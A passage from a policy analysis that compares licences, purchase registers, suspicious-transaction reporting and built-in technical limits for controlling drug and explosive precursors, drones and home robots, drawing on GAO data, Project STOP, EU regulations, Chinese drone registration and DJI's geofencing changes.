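The split becomes useful once a machine acts on its own. EU law counts someone as the pilot of an automatic flight if they monitor it and can step in at any time. It classes flights in which no pilot can intervene as autonomous operations, which fall outside the rules for ordinary hobby flying. A home robot that tidies the kitchen while its owner is at work would belong in that second group. Someone is still responsible for the robot, but a test of steering skill would not apply because nobody steers it.

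The owner could still be responsible for some things, such as which rooms the robot may enter, whether it works around small children, and whether its updates are installed. A short test could cover these. Holding the owner responsible for what the robot's software does in a situation the owner never foresaw would be unfair, and also pointless, since no exam would have improved the software's behaviour. That responsibility belongs with the company that trains and updates the software.

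Remote control complicates licensing further. When a remote worker steers a home robot such as NEO through a task, that worker is the closest equivalent to the person flying a drone. A licence held by the customer would not cover the person whose skill matters, whom the customer may never meet. The FAA faced a similar problem when it proposed rules in August 2025 for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Its proposal made the organisation that runs the flights responsible, required it to appoint a supervisor, and did not require a pilot's certificate for each flight. A robot maker that employs remote workers could hold a licence on the same terms, with a duty to vet and train them.

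Owners who write their own programs for a robot such as Unitree's R1 are a harder case, because they take on part of the maker's role without the maker's testing or staff. Requiring a competence test to unlock the robot's basic controls would affect this small group but not ordinary households, although many test-takers would be students and researchers whose universities already supervise them.

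## Purchase registers and the tracking of machines

Unlike a licence, which limits in advance who may have a product, a register lets almost anyone buy and records who did. Authorities can use that record to stop a sale at the counter, look for suspicious patterns across many sales, or find the buyer after a crime. Stopping a sale requires shops to share their records within seconds, but a detective can use a record that is months old if nobody has deleted it.

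### Blocked sales in the United States

The National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), an electronic system funded by the makers of pseudoephedrine medicines, links pharmacy logbooks across the states that use it. If a customer has already reached a legal limit or is too young to buy, the clerk receives an alert to refuse the sale.

GAO reported in 2013 that pharmacies in 11 states had made about 15.5 million sales through NPLEx in 2011 and blocked 435,000 more. In the first seven months of 2012, with 17 states taking part, they made 18.7 million sales and blocked 500,000. Blocks made up about 2.7% of attempts in 2011 and 2.6% in 2012. Nobody knows how many of the blocked customers wanted to make methamphetamine. An allergy sufferer who mistakenly tries to buy again too soon is also blocked, and one buyer can be blocked several times in an afternoon.

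GAO also counted laboratory incidents in the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest.

| State | Tracking began | Incidents in 2007 | Incidents in 2009 | Incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | June 2008 | 310 | 743 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 114 | 784 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 603 | 1,494 | 2,326 |

The 2011 figures may even be too low. For much of that year, the DEA had no money to clean up laboratories, so local police had less reason to report them.

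GAO concluded that tracking helped to enforce the purchase limits but had not reduced laboratory incidents. The counts alone can't prove that tracking had no effect, because incidents were rising nationwide and might have risen faster without it. But a large benefit seems unlikely, since incidents in Oklahoma rose almost ninefold in four years.

Part of the explanation is that groups pool legal purchases. The system adds up purchases by identity, so it does not block a group whose members all stay under the limit. False identities weaken it for the same reason. In 2012 Tennessee officers found at least eight people who had bought under more than 70 false identities in nine months, and the system had blocked only one of their purchases.

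### Why blocking a sale can cost the police a lead

The records were more useful to investigators. A narcotics task force in Tennessee set the system to send an email whenever a particular suspect bought pseudoephedrine, and learned that the suspect was selling it to a methamphetamine producer in Mississippi. An official in Iowa described using the records to estimate how much a suspect had diverted and to identify shops that might have video of the purchases. Other officers told GAO that they found laboratories through informants, hotlines and traffic stops, and used the register only afterwards, as evidence.

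Blocking illegal purchases also conflicted with investigating them. Indiana and Tennessee had earlier used systems that let an illegal purchase go through and reported it to the police, who could then make an arrest or get a search warrant. NPLEx blocked the purchase instead, and officers in both states said that suspects had become harder to identify and that investigations took longer. A regulator who designs a register should decide early whether blocking or investigating matters more, since a system that refuses every unlawful sale also warns the buyer and leaves no offence to investigate.

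### Project STOP and its conflicting results

The Australian state of Queensland let pharmacists decide whether to sell. Under Project STOP, which began there in November 2005, the pharmacist enters the number on the customer's photo ID. If the same ID has a recent purchase against it, the pharmacist sees the customer's purchases over the previous 100 days and can sell, refuse, or make a "safety sale". In a safety sale, usually made to avoid a confrontation, the pharmacist hands over the medicine but records a concern. This preserves a lead that an automatic block would destroy, but the customer still gets the medicine.

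Ferris, Devaney and colleagues studied eight years of these records in *Assessing the utility of Project STOP in reducing pseudoephedrine diversion* (2016). In an average month, pharmacists refused 2.4% of requests and made safety sales in another 2.1%. Both became more common until July 2010, then declined by about 2% a month. The number of people who made 21 or more purchases in a year fell from 648 in 2010 to 461 in 2013. That suggests fewer people were trying to buy for laboratories, or at least fewer were trying under their own names.

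Ferris and colleagues set the threshold at 21 purchases a year because an adult with several colds a year would need about ten packs, which they doubled to be cautious. The typical buyer above the threshold made 26 purchases a year. If each was a standard pack, that is less than 19 grams of pseudoephedrine, whereas the American limit of 9 grams in 30 days allows almost 110 grams a year. A register can therefore identify unusual buyers even when the amounts they buy are far below any sensible legal limit.

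The police's own alarm flagged 1,289 people over the eight years. Ferris and colleagues compare this with 3,149 heavy buyers and conclude that the alarm missed many of them. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because 3,149 is the sum of eight yearly counts, so someone who bought heavily in four years is counted four times. Their advice to replace the single alarm with several indicators still seems right.

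The effect on laboratories is much less clear. Police detections fell by about 1.1% a month from January 2004, well before Project STOP began, until July 2008. They then rose by 8.6% a month until August 2009, which means they nearly tripled, and levelled off. (Giommoni and colleagues list these figures as changes per 100,000 people, but they are monthly percentages.)

In *Pharmaceutical sales of pseudoephedrine*, Mazerolle, McGuffog and colleagues (2016) tested monthly police records from 1996 to 2011 for a change in November 2005. Production incidents fell, but a change that large would occur by chance about one time in seven if electronic tracking had no effect. Possession didn't change, and supply incidents rose significantly. The paper's conclusion that electronic tracking can reduce domestic production is stronger than this result supports.

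McGuffog studied treatment admissions in a 2012 doctoral thesis. According to Giommoni and colleagues, the thesis found about 33 more admissions in the month after the launch, a steady decline after another rule in January 2006, and about 32 more admissions when recording sales became compulsory in 2008.

These studies don't come from rival camps. Mazerolle, McGuffog and Ferris wrote one of the papers together. The results differ for reasons that have more to do with the measurements and the timing:

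- **Police effort.** Supply incidents and laboratory detections go up when the police look harder. In 2008 Queensland trained more officers to recognise laboratories and gave district intelligence officers access to the register, so some of the extra detections may be a success for Project STOP.
- **The starting date.** Only 13 of 951 pharmacies used the system at launch, and use didn't pass 90% until June 2008. A test for a sudden change in November 2005 looks for the effect of something that hardly existed yet. For the same reason, it is unlikely that Project STOP caused the jump in treatment admissions a month later.
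- **Other changes.** New controls on chemicals and equipment in 2008 pushed production into smaller laboratories, so the number of laboratories could rise while each made less.
- **Outside supply.** Queensland was the only state with the system until the national roll-out, and medicine could come in from its neighbours.

Project STOP probably made pharmacies a less convenient source for drug makers, but none of the three studies shows that Queensland ended up with less methamphetamine.

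A register also depends on the person who fills it in. In a survey reported in Pharmacy Daily's *Project STOP researched* (2013), 77% of about 600 pharmacists said they always used the system. The respondents were volunteers, so the true share may have been lower. Pharmacists were more willing to take part in the system if they knew what the police did with their information, which a police force could tell them with little effort.

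### Attackers who gave their real names

Under its first regulation on explosives precursors, the EU let countries choose a register for three of the seven restricted chemicals, and six countries did so for at least one. In its 2018 assessment, the European Commission harshly criticized registers because terrorists, especially those planning to die, were willing to identify themselves when buying. After attacks, investigators had reportedly found many cases in which the attackers had bought precursors in several places under their real names.

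The Commission gave no number of cases and withheld details of attacks for security reasons, so outsiders can't check how common this was. It also partly blamed delay. A register can't alert the police in time to prevent an attack if the list stays in the shop until an inspector asks for it. Faster reporting would have helped only if someone had been looking for the right pattern, which Queensland's experience suggests is difficult.

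When the EU abolished these registers in 2019, it still required sellers to keep records of their transactions. According to the regulation's preamble, this is because a bomb-maker may use a chemical long after buying it, and investigators need to identify everyone in the supply chain. So the EU now relies on licences and bans to keep chemicals away from attackers, and on records to find out afterwards where the chemicals came from.

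### How drones identify themselves

Once a bottle leaves the shop, a chemical register has nothing more to add. A drone can go on reporting for years. In the United States, Remote ID works in four steps:

1. The owner registers with the FAA online, pays $5 and receives a number that is valid for three years. Hobbyists don't have to register drones under 250 grams.
2. The owner marks the number on the outside of the drone.
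3. In flight, the drone broadcasts a serial number or temporary code, its position, height and speed, and the position of the pilot's controller. Older drones can carry an add-on module that gives the take-off point instead.
4. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can pick up the signal, but only the FAA can match the code to a name, which it can give to the police.

EU countries register drone operators, and each operator puts a single registration number on every drone they own. Operators must register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more, or if it is lighter but has a camera and is not a toy. Since January 2024, most drones with the heavier class labels, and all drones that need an authorisation to fly, have had to broadcast identifying information. The UK introduced a similar requirement for newer class-marked models in January 2026 and will extend it in January 2028 to most other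 camera drones of 100 grams or more.

These thresholds matter a good deal for small, cheap machines such as the DJI Neo, a $199 camera drone that weighs 135 grams.

| Place | Must the owner register? | Must the drone broadcast? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No |
| EU | Yes, because it has a camera | No |
| UK | Yes | From January 2028 |

Because the thresholds are based on safety, they leave out some of the machines best suited to spying or to flying a phone into a prison.

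American police were slow to use the system. In June 2024, three months after the FAA began full enforcement, GAO reported that the state and local police it interviewed knew little about Remote ID. It also found that the FAA had no plan or timetable for giving them direct access to the names behind the codes. A year later, a presidential order required the FAA to provide that access automatically and in real time. Police can already find a pilot without knowing the pilot's name. In December 2024, Boston police used drone-monitoring equipment to locate two men who were flying dangerously close to Logan airport, and arrested them. The police didn't say whether the equipment relied on Remote ID.

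Compliance is hard to measure because neither Remote ID sensors nor the FAA's register can count the people who ignore the rules. To estimate the share of pilots who comply, researchers would also need radar or cameras at the sensor sites to count the drones that don't broadcast Remote ID.

### China's activation lock

China has gone furthest in tying a machine to a person. Since 1 May 2026, it has required new drones to be inoperable until their owners register under their real names, and again after deactivation, according to China Daily (2025). A companion standard requires drones to send their identity, location, speed and status to the authorities from the moment they are switched on. Owners of existing drones have 12 months to comply with the registration rule (Caixin Global, *China mandates real name registration for drones to curb illegal flights*, 2025). Older drones can use add-on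 modules for in-flight identification for now, and the final deadline is in May 2029, according to *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China*, a Chinese paper for the UN's aviation agency, ICAO.

The lock handles resale better than a shop register can. If the first owner deactivates the drone before selling it, the buyer has to register before it will fly. An owner who doesn't deactivate it remains the registered person, and the police will come to them first if something goes wrong, so the law gives sellers a selfish reason to keep the register accurate.

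Further rules close some gaps. From January 2027, China will require a unique product code on each drone's packaging and body, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The identification system must also resist tampering, and drones must store their flight data (Chinascope's *China Announces Mandates of National Real-Name Registration and Identification of Civilian Drones*).

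The American drone signal is broadcast to anyone nearby, and no central computer has to collect it. The Chinese message travels over wired and mobile networks to the authorities, so the state can keep a record of flights across the country. Such a record makes it far easier to search for patterns and to follow an individual.

It is too early to know whether the lock reduces illegal flights, and a simple comparison before and after May 2026 will mislead because the largest maker, DJI, already had a lock. DJI's *China Compliance Sample* (2024), a guide for software developers, explains that drones activated in mainland China since January 2024 can't take off normally without real-name registration. Violations by private drones were still rising in late 2025, according to Sixth Tone's *China Mandates Registration, Real-Time Tracking for Civilian Drones* (2025), but the number of drones was probably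 rising too, so this isn't strong evidence against registration.

Registration has at least reached many machines. Shanghai had about 220,000 drones under real-name registration at the end of 2025 (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to implement new drone regulations* (2026)). That is over a quarter of the number on the US register, although the US register undercounts hobbyists' drones.

The paperwork for drone owners in China can be confusing. In July 2026 Wang Qiang, head of the police ministry's traffic bureau, said that owners must register and activate their drones on the national platform, check the airspace before every flight, and apply for permission to fly in controlled areas. Owners in Hunan province must also register on a separate police platform, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Tightens Drone Airspace Enforcement* (2026). The same article describes a man hired to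 survey a mountain who flew a drone at 500 metres, over four times the legal ceiling, without permission. Police checked the evidence at the scene and fined him 3,000 yuan (about $418). Nothing in the article suggests that tracking led them to him.

### Tracing, deterrence and false alarms

Tracing should work better for drones than it did for chemicals. If a registered drone crashes in a prison yard, the police can use its serial number to find the owner. A live signal is better still, because it can lead them to the person holding the controller, even if somebody else bought the drone.

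Deterrence depends on whether the person minds being found. Most of the hobbyists who flew into World Cup airspace presumably did not want a fine, and an owner who knows that the drone broadcasts the controller's position may decide not to fly there. The attackers in the Commission's account would not have cared. A paid smuggler does care, and so is unlikely to fly a drone that broadcasts. Remote ID can still help a little with smugglers. If most lawful drones broadcast, one that appears on radar near a prison without broadcasting deserves attention first. But this requires radar or another detector at the prison, and it fails wherever the law exempts light drones from broadcasting.

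Searching flight records for patterns tends to produce far more false alarms than real cases when the crime is rare. Shanghai has more than 3.2 million drone flights a year. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 has a criminal purpose, or 320 flights, and that a program catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would produce about 32,000 false alarms, or 100 for each real case. Searches work better when they start from something known, such as a list of prisons or a suspect's name, as the Tennessee task force's did.

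Drone controls have no useful equivalent to blocking a sale when the buyer needs only one drone. The closest is the activation lock, which blocks anyone without a verified identity, whatever they intend to do.

Governments can also use registers for purposes that owners didn't expect. Beijing, for example, made owners register their drones to keep them, and then banned possession. There is no report that officials used the register to find owners, but a hobbyist elsewhere could reasonably conclude that registering is risky. A government that wants high compliance should limit by law how it may use the register.

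### Home robots and logs kept inside the machine

In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a US federal appeals court rejected a claim that Remote ID is an unconstitutional search. The court reasoned that drone pilots generally can't expect the location of a drone and its controls to be private during a flight in the open air. That reasoning doesn't extend to a robot in a bedroom, where people expect more privacy than almost anywhere else.

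A home robot that reported its position would reveal when the household sleeps, when the house is empty, and perhaps which room an ill relative stays in. Reporting its actions would reveal more. Whoever held the data would also become a target for burglars and hackers. The benefit would be small, because a robot that never leaves the house can't smuggle anything into a prison, and the police have little reason to know where it is.

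A register of owners is easier to defend than tracking the machines. Registration at first start-up, as with Chinese drones, would keep the list current after a resale without requiring the robot to report anything once it is registered.

A log stored only in the robot would give investigators of accidents and takeovers most of the information that live reporting could. Many cars have a recorder that saves data from the last seconds before a crash. Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to read them, except in a few cases such as safety research and emergencies. A robot could similarly record its movements, the commands it received and its software version, leave out sound and video, and overwrite everything after a month.

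Such a log would help with harms a purchase register doesn't address. If a robot knocked over a child, investigators could tell whether the owner gave a careless order or the software made a mistake. If a stranger took control, the log might show where the commands came from, provided the intruder couldn't erase it. The maker should therefore store the log separately from the software that runs the robot and protect it against tampering, as the Chinese drone standard requires for identification.

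An owner with something to hide can destroy a log kept in the robot by destroying the robot itself. Regulators could reasonably accept that risk in private homes. The case for live reporting is stronger for heavy delivery robots or humanoids that walk in public streets, and there the rules for drones are a better guide than the rules for household products.

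## Reports of suspicious purchases, and voluntary programmes

With suspicious-transaction reports, sellers tell the police only about purchases that look wrong, whereas a register lists every buyer and leaves the police to work out which ones are dangerous. Most honest customers never notice the reporting system. Its value depends on how well a shop assistant or a computer program can tell a bomb-maker from someone buying chemicals to clean a swimming pool.

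### The 24-hour rule

Sellers of listed explosives precursors in the EU, and online marketplaces, must report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours. Every member state must keep its contact point open day and night, according to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019). The reporting duty also covers sales to businesses and chemicals that anyone may buy without a licence, such as acetone.

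A transaction is suspicious if the seller has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will use the chemical to make an explosive. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) list some signs, such as a customer who doesn't know what the product is normally for, or who turns down a weaker one that would work. A single sign may or may not justify a report. The Commission shares further guidance on this point only with a committee of officials and industry experts.

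Sellers may refuse a suspicious sale but don't have to. A frightened shop assistant can complete the sale and report it afterwards.

The 24 hours start when the seller decides that a transaction is suspicious, which may be long after the sale. The guidelines recommend that sellers also review past sales, perhaps weekly or monthly. A monthly check could easily come too late, since the European Commission found in 2018 that terrorists sometimes prepare an attack in about two weeks.

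### The Frankfurt cycle race

The best-known success came under the EU's earlier law, which also required reports. In April 2015 a supply store near Frankfurt told the police that a couple had bought chemicals that could be used to make a bomb. They had bought three litres of hydrogen peroxide under a false name, according to Euronews' *Turkish-German man jailed in connection with plans for a bomb attack* (2016). Police searched their home and found a pipe bomb, an assault rifle, ammunition and a bazooka grenade. Officials cancelled a May Day cycle race because the couple had reportedly been scouting its route. Euronews reports that the race later went ahead.

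The European Commission cites the case as a planned attack that police thwarted with the help of a shop's report. But the court found too little evidence that the man, whom the press named as Halil D., had considered an attack, according to DW's *German bombmaker sentenced over illegal arms* (2016). It sentenced him to two and a half years for possessing illegal weapons and falsifying documents. He said that he had made the pipe bomb as a teenager and forgotten about it, and his wife said they had bought the chemicals to remove mould.

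The report was still valuable because it led police to a store of weapons in the home of a man with reported ties to Islamist extremists. The police already knew him for assault and other offences, which the shop couldn't have known, but they didn't know about the hydrogen peroxide until the shop told them.

### Few reports, and fewer from shops

The Commission says that reports have helped to stop attacks in several cases, but it names only this one. It also found that reporting varied significantly between member states and that accurate figures on suspicious transactions were rarely available. Its evaluation gives a count for one unnamed country of 5 million people, which recorded close to 150 reports after the law came into force. That is 30 to 45 a year, depending on whether one counts from 2013, when the law entered into force, or 2014, when it began to apply. The total includes thefts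 and disappearances, and most of the reports came from the police and other authorities, so shops may have sent only a handful each year.

A low number of reports could mean that few people tried to buy precursors for bombs, or that shops failed to notice those who did. A rise is also ambiguous. Member states said they received more reports after the law took effect, and the Commission attributed this partly to greater awareness among sellers.

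Market research in one member state found that many retailers didn't know they sold precursors, and so didn't know that the law applied to them. The Commission called this research recent, but its source is a British government document from 2014, the year the rules began to apply, so awareness may have improved since. The old law didn't require labels on chemicals that were subject only to reporting, and shops with high staff turnover had to keep training people to recognise them. Under the 2019 law, a supplier must tell the next business in the supply chain that a product is subject to reporting.

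Test purchases are a better way to find out what shops do. One member state that regularly sends out "mystery shoppers", inspectors who pose as customers, reported that restricted chemicals had become harder to buy. Those visits test whether shops follow the sales restrictions, but inspectors could also act suspiciously and count how many shops report them. Real bomb-makers are too rare for that share to be measured from their purchases, and without it nobody can say how good shops are at spotting them.

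### Outreach in the United States

American authorities have relied more on persuasion. The FBI contacts retailers that carry hydrogen peroxide, such as pool and beauty suppliers. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives works with farm suppliers to encourage reports of suspicious interest in ammonium nitrate. National campaigns go back to Be Aware for America in 1995.

The National Academies committee recommended more federal support for such programmes. It argued that every control depends on training, because staff who can't recognise a listed product will not enforce a ban, check a licence or fill in a register properly. It thought training would work best if company leaders helped design it, and that audits or inspections should check whether staff had learned from it.

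Trade groups told the committee that their programmes covered most businesses in certain industries, and more than 90% in some. These figures measure membership, not how many bombs the programmes prevented. The groups also work mainly with bulk quantities or with particular kinds of retailer, such as farm suppliers. Online sellers with no trade association are the hardest to reach and probably need the training most. The committee described the evidence that companies are willing to take part as anecdotal, and suggested that governments might have to offset some of the companies' costs.

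### Ten bomb-makers in a million purchases

Even well-trained sellers raise mostly false alarms because the crime is so rare, and searches of drone flight records have the same problem. The following figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose customers make one million purchases of a listed chemical, and ten of the buyers want to build a bomb. A screening system flags 90% of the malicious purchases and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

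- Malicious purchases flagged: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- Honest purchases flagged: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000
- Share of flags that are real: 9 ÷ 10,009 ≈ 0.09%, or about one in 1,100

Catching all ten bomb-makers would hardly change the share of flagged customers who are bomb-makers. Cutting the rate at which honest customers are wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share about tenfold, to roughly one in 110. A regulator should therefore focus mainly on reducing false alarms, even if that means missing an occasional real case.

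The system might still be worth having. If the police spent half an hour on each flag, checking all the flags from a million purchases would take about 5,000 hours, or three officers for a year. Many governments would assign three officers to find nine bomb-makers, but they would be less willing to do so to find nine people who fly phones into prisons. The checks would also burden the 10,000 honest customers who were flagged, particularly if officers visited them at home.

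Banks face a milder version of the problem. FIU-Nederland, the Dutch agency that collects reports of unusual financial transactions, received almost 3.5 million reports in 2024 and declared 118,408 transactions suspicious, about 3.4%, according to its *Annual review 2024*. In 2023 it received just over 2 million reports and declared 180,578 transactions suspicious. More reports don't necessarily produce more cases, although some of the transactions declared suspicious may have been reported in an earlier year. The Dutch share is much higher than in the example, presumably because money laundering is far more common than bomb-making.

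Unlike the system in the example, shop assistants in a country that gets 30 to 45 reports a year are almost certainly flagging far fewer than 1% of purchases, so the police there have few false alarms to deal with but probably miss many real cases.

A shop assistant has some advantages over software. The assistant can ask what the product is for and suggest something weaker, which clears most honest customers in seconds. The National Academies committee noted that some suspicious behaviour may be noticeable only in person.

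However, shop assistants get almost no practice at spotting malicious buyers. In the example, one purchase in 100,000 is malicious, so a shop that sold the chemical 1,000 times a year would encounter a bomb-maker about once a century. The European guidelines recommend that the authorities tell sellers what became of their reports. They also warn against discrimination, which is a risk whenever staff have no real clues.

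Software can link a customer's purchases over several months, which a shop assistant working a single shift can't do. But it can't detect that a customer looks nervous, and online sellers seem to ask fewer questions. In a European Commission consultation with 83 respondents, 24% said a physical shop had asked them to show a professional purpose, and 15% said an online seller had. The perpetrators of one attack had bought chemicals online that were subject only to reporting.

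The guidelines suggest using software to search for unusual patterns and trained people to review the results. If reviewers could clear 95% of the honest buyers in the example with a short enquiry, the police would receive about 500 false alarms instead of 10,000. Marketplaces don't have to monitor everything their users do, and they aren't liable for a transaction they miss if their procedures were reasonable.

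EU lawmakers may soon require marketplaces that carry drug precursors to verify a seller's authorisation before a listing goes live, which is much easier than judging a stranger's intentions. Two committees of the European Parliament backed draft rules to this effect in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026).

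### What robot makers can see

A duty on robot shops to report suspicious purchases, like the right to refuse a customer, would be useful mainly for very large orders. The maker often knows more than the shop, because many robots connect to its cloud service. A drone maker might notice repeated attempts to fly near a prison. A company whose staff steer home robots remotely, as 1X's sometimes do, might see a person being hurt. But a general duty to look for misuse would make every connected robot a possible informant on its owner's household, and because the crimes are rare, it would produce many false alarms, as in the example. A better rule would require makers to report only what they come across in their normal work, such as an emergency that a remote worker sees or a suspicious request to a support desk.

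Makers can report attacks on their own products more reliably than suspicious purchases, because they are describing something that has happened instead of predicting what a customer will do. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software, has required manufacturers to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a notice from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, confirms that the duty has begun. The law's full technical requirements apply only from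 December 2027.

The reports go to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team. According to TechTarget, a technology news site, severe incidents include those that compromise sensitive data or involve malicious code running in a product, while routine bugs and flaws that the maker fixes before anyone exploits them don't count. These definitions apply to consumer robots roughly as follows.

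| Event | Must the maker report it under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Attackers exploit a flaw to take control of home robots | Yes |
| Researchers find a flaw that nobody has exploited | No |
| A robot regularly sends data to its maker, as designed | Probably not |
| A robot's software misjudges a distance and it knocks over a child | Not unless an attack caused it |
| An owner uses a robot to spy on a neighbour | No |

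The Act therefore deals mainly with takeover. It wouldn't have required Unitree to report that its G1 humanoid was sending data to remote servers, or to report the flaws that researchers found in the G1 in 2025 unless somebody had exploited them.

The reporting duty covers products sold before the Act applies in full, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) by the law firm Hogan Lovells. It continues after the maker stops supporting a product, according to *CRA reporting obligations* by Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm. This matters for robots, which may stay in homes long after the last software update.

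However, makers have to report only what they know. Addleshaw Goddard notes that they needn't search their older products for problems, although a customer's complaint or a news story can start the reporting deadline. A company that pays little attention to its robots will have less to report than a careful one, much like the shops that didn't know they sold precursors. Regulators should therefore be slow to treat a maker with many reports as more dangerous.

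### The 2022 pledge not to arm robots

Robot makers have also tried a voluntary programme. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robotics companies promised in an open letter not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also said they would review customers' intended uses when possible and look into technical features that could reduce the risk.

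The letter gave customers and employees a public promise they could hold the companies to. It did not create an inspector, a penalty or a duty to publish how many buyers the companies had turned away, so outsiders can't tell whether it has prevented any sales. It also applied only to the companies that signed. Ghost Robotics, an American company whose robot dog had appeared with a rifle on its back at a military trade show in 2021, did not sign. AGIBOT, one of the two largest makers of humanoid robots in 2025, didn't exist at the time.

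Events since then suggest that the pledge has had little effect on what buyers do. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle during a military exercise in Cambodia. The machine resembled a Unitree model. Unitree has denied selling to China's military, but the military could have obtained the robot from another buyer. That year another American company began selling the public a robot dog fitted with a flamethrower.

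The promise to review customers has the same weakness as a shop's report, since both rely on what the buyer says before the sale. Signatories could make the promise more credible by publishing each year how many customers they refused and how many armed robots they traced to their own sales.

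## Limits built into the product

The companies that promised in 2022 not to arm their robots also said they would look into technical features that could make misuse harder. Such *built-in limits*, which makers create through formulation, hardware or software, apply to every buyer and require no work from shop staff. They can also reduce accidents and hijackings, which checks on buyers miss, because they restrict the machine whoever controls it.

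### Weaker chemicals and harmless replacements

In 1996 the US Congress ordered the Treasury to study whether it was practical to make common explosive ingredients inert, according to the department's *Progress Report* on the study. In 2018 the National Academies committee still listed substitute chemicals as a subject for research.

The committee's easiest example was the cold pack. Some packs contain ammonium nitrate because it absorbs heat as it dissolves, but other salts do the same and are useless for making bombs. Oxidisers, the chemicals that supply oxygen to a reaction, may be impossible to replace because they do the same chemical job in the household product as in the bomb. Even where a replacement exists, finding it and changing the product costs money. Few customers will pay more for a cold pack that terrorists can't use, and the committee thought companies would need a clear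 incentive to make the change.

A replacement can also be worse for honest users. After the 2006 law put pseudoephedrine behind the counter, many manufacturers used phenylephrine instead in the cold remedies they kept on open shelves. In 2023, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that phenylephrine taken by mouth doesn't relieve a blocked nose. The change kept an ingredient for methamphetamine off open shelves, but people with colds spent years buying a medicine that did little for them.

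Where no good replacement exists, a regulator can cap the strength of the product. EU law lets anyone buy hydrogen peroxide of up to 12%, and member states can license private buyers for up to 35%. A US security rule for chemical facilities applies only at 35% or above. The National Academies committee noted that this threshold excludes most products in shops, although weaker solutions can also be misused. It found that agencies used a wide range of thresholds, which may confuse honest businesses without stopping bomb-makers, and it asked for a systematic study.

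A cap also has to apply to the version that misusers buy. The 2005 US rule on mixtures containing more than 20% acetic anhydride did not change the heroin market, probably because producers were using the pure chemical. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that the rule was still useful because it closed off mixtures as a fallback before producers needed them.

Controlling a substitute chemical early may plausibly keep producers from switching to it, but this is hard to test, because a switch that never happened would not show up in a comparison of heroin prices before and after 2005. The surge in production of sodium permanganate, which American regulators did not control until 2006, offers some support. Early controls burden few legitimate customers if the substitute is rarely used, but many if it is a common household product.

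### No-fly zones in drone software

Software lets a manufacturer restrict a machine in many more ways than a chemist can restrict a liquid. DJI introduced no-fly zones in its drones in 2013, according to Fortune (2015). The drone compared its satellite position with a map of restricted areas, and its response depended on the type of zone.

*No Fly Zones / Restricted Areas*, a help page from DroneDeploy, whose app flies DJI drones, describes DJI's types of zone. In a red zone the drone would not take off unless DJI had manually approved the flight. In a yellow zone a user whose identity DJI had verified could unlock the drone, so DJI was in effect running a small licensing system. Green zones mostly called for caution. The block on take-off worked even when another company's app was controlling the drone.

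No law required these limits. After drones came close to aircraft near John F. Kennedy airport in 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require the technology in every drone sold in the United States. The bill stalled, and Fortune suggested that this might not matter because the industry seemed willing to deal with the problem on its own.

About a decade later, DJI changed its policy. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its American apps would treat the old no-fly zones as "enhanced warning zones", where pilots get a warning they can dismiss, and would show official FAA data in place of DJI's own. It had made a similar change in the EU in 2024, and in November 2025 it extended the change to all its remaining international markets. DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) called it the company's most dramatic shift in airspace guidance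 in more than ten years.

DJI gave several reasons in a reply to critics:

- The change returns control to the pilot.
- In over ten years, regulators had never required geofencing, and had chosen Remote ID, automated flight approvals near airports and training instead.
- The system had always been a tool for education, not enforcement.
- The EU had seen no evidence of increased risk since the change there.

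DJI's first two reasons are the stronger ones. The law holds the drone's pilot responsible, and the old system could ground people who had permission to fly until DJI dealt with their request. The claim that the system was purely educational is harder to accept, because the system stopped drones from taking off. The claim about Europe is also weak, since DJI gave no figures and drone sightings by aircraft pilots rarely identify the make.

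The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) pointed out that pilots could bypass the warning, and questioned whether they could be trusted to follow the rules when an unauthorised DJI drone had just hit a firefighting aircraft. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) noted that the change came while drones were interfering with the response to the Los Angeles wildfires. But the collision happened on 9 January, four days before the American change, so the old system hadn't kept that pilot away.

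The 2026 World Cup is a better argument for the critics. Very few of the people whose drones the FBI seized were malicious. A hobbyist may dismiss a warning but will probably go home if the drone won't take off. A temporary block around each stadium on match days might therefore have prevented many of the incursions, but nobody has published how many of the drones were DJI's.

Because the limit was in software, it could be introduced quickly and withdrawn just as quickly. A regulator that wants to rely on such a limit has to require it, even while makers are providing it voluntarily.

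### Speed, force and payload

The EU requires built-in limits on some drones through its class marks, including a speed limit on the two lightest classes. Most classes also have a built-in height limit, normally 120 metres above the take-off point. Drones in the heavier of those two classes must either weigh less than 900 grams or transfer less than 80 joules of energy to a person's head in a collision. Drones in the class for traditional model aircraft may not have automatic flight modes beyond help with stability. Drones in several classes must warn the pilot about restricted airspace, but the rules don't require the drone to stop, so DJI's warnings are consistent with European law.

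Speed limits are effective against injuries because the energy of a moving machine rises with the square of its speed:

E = ½ × m × v²

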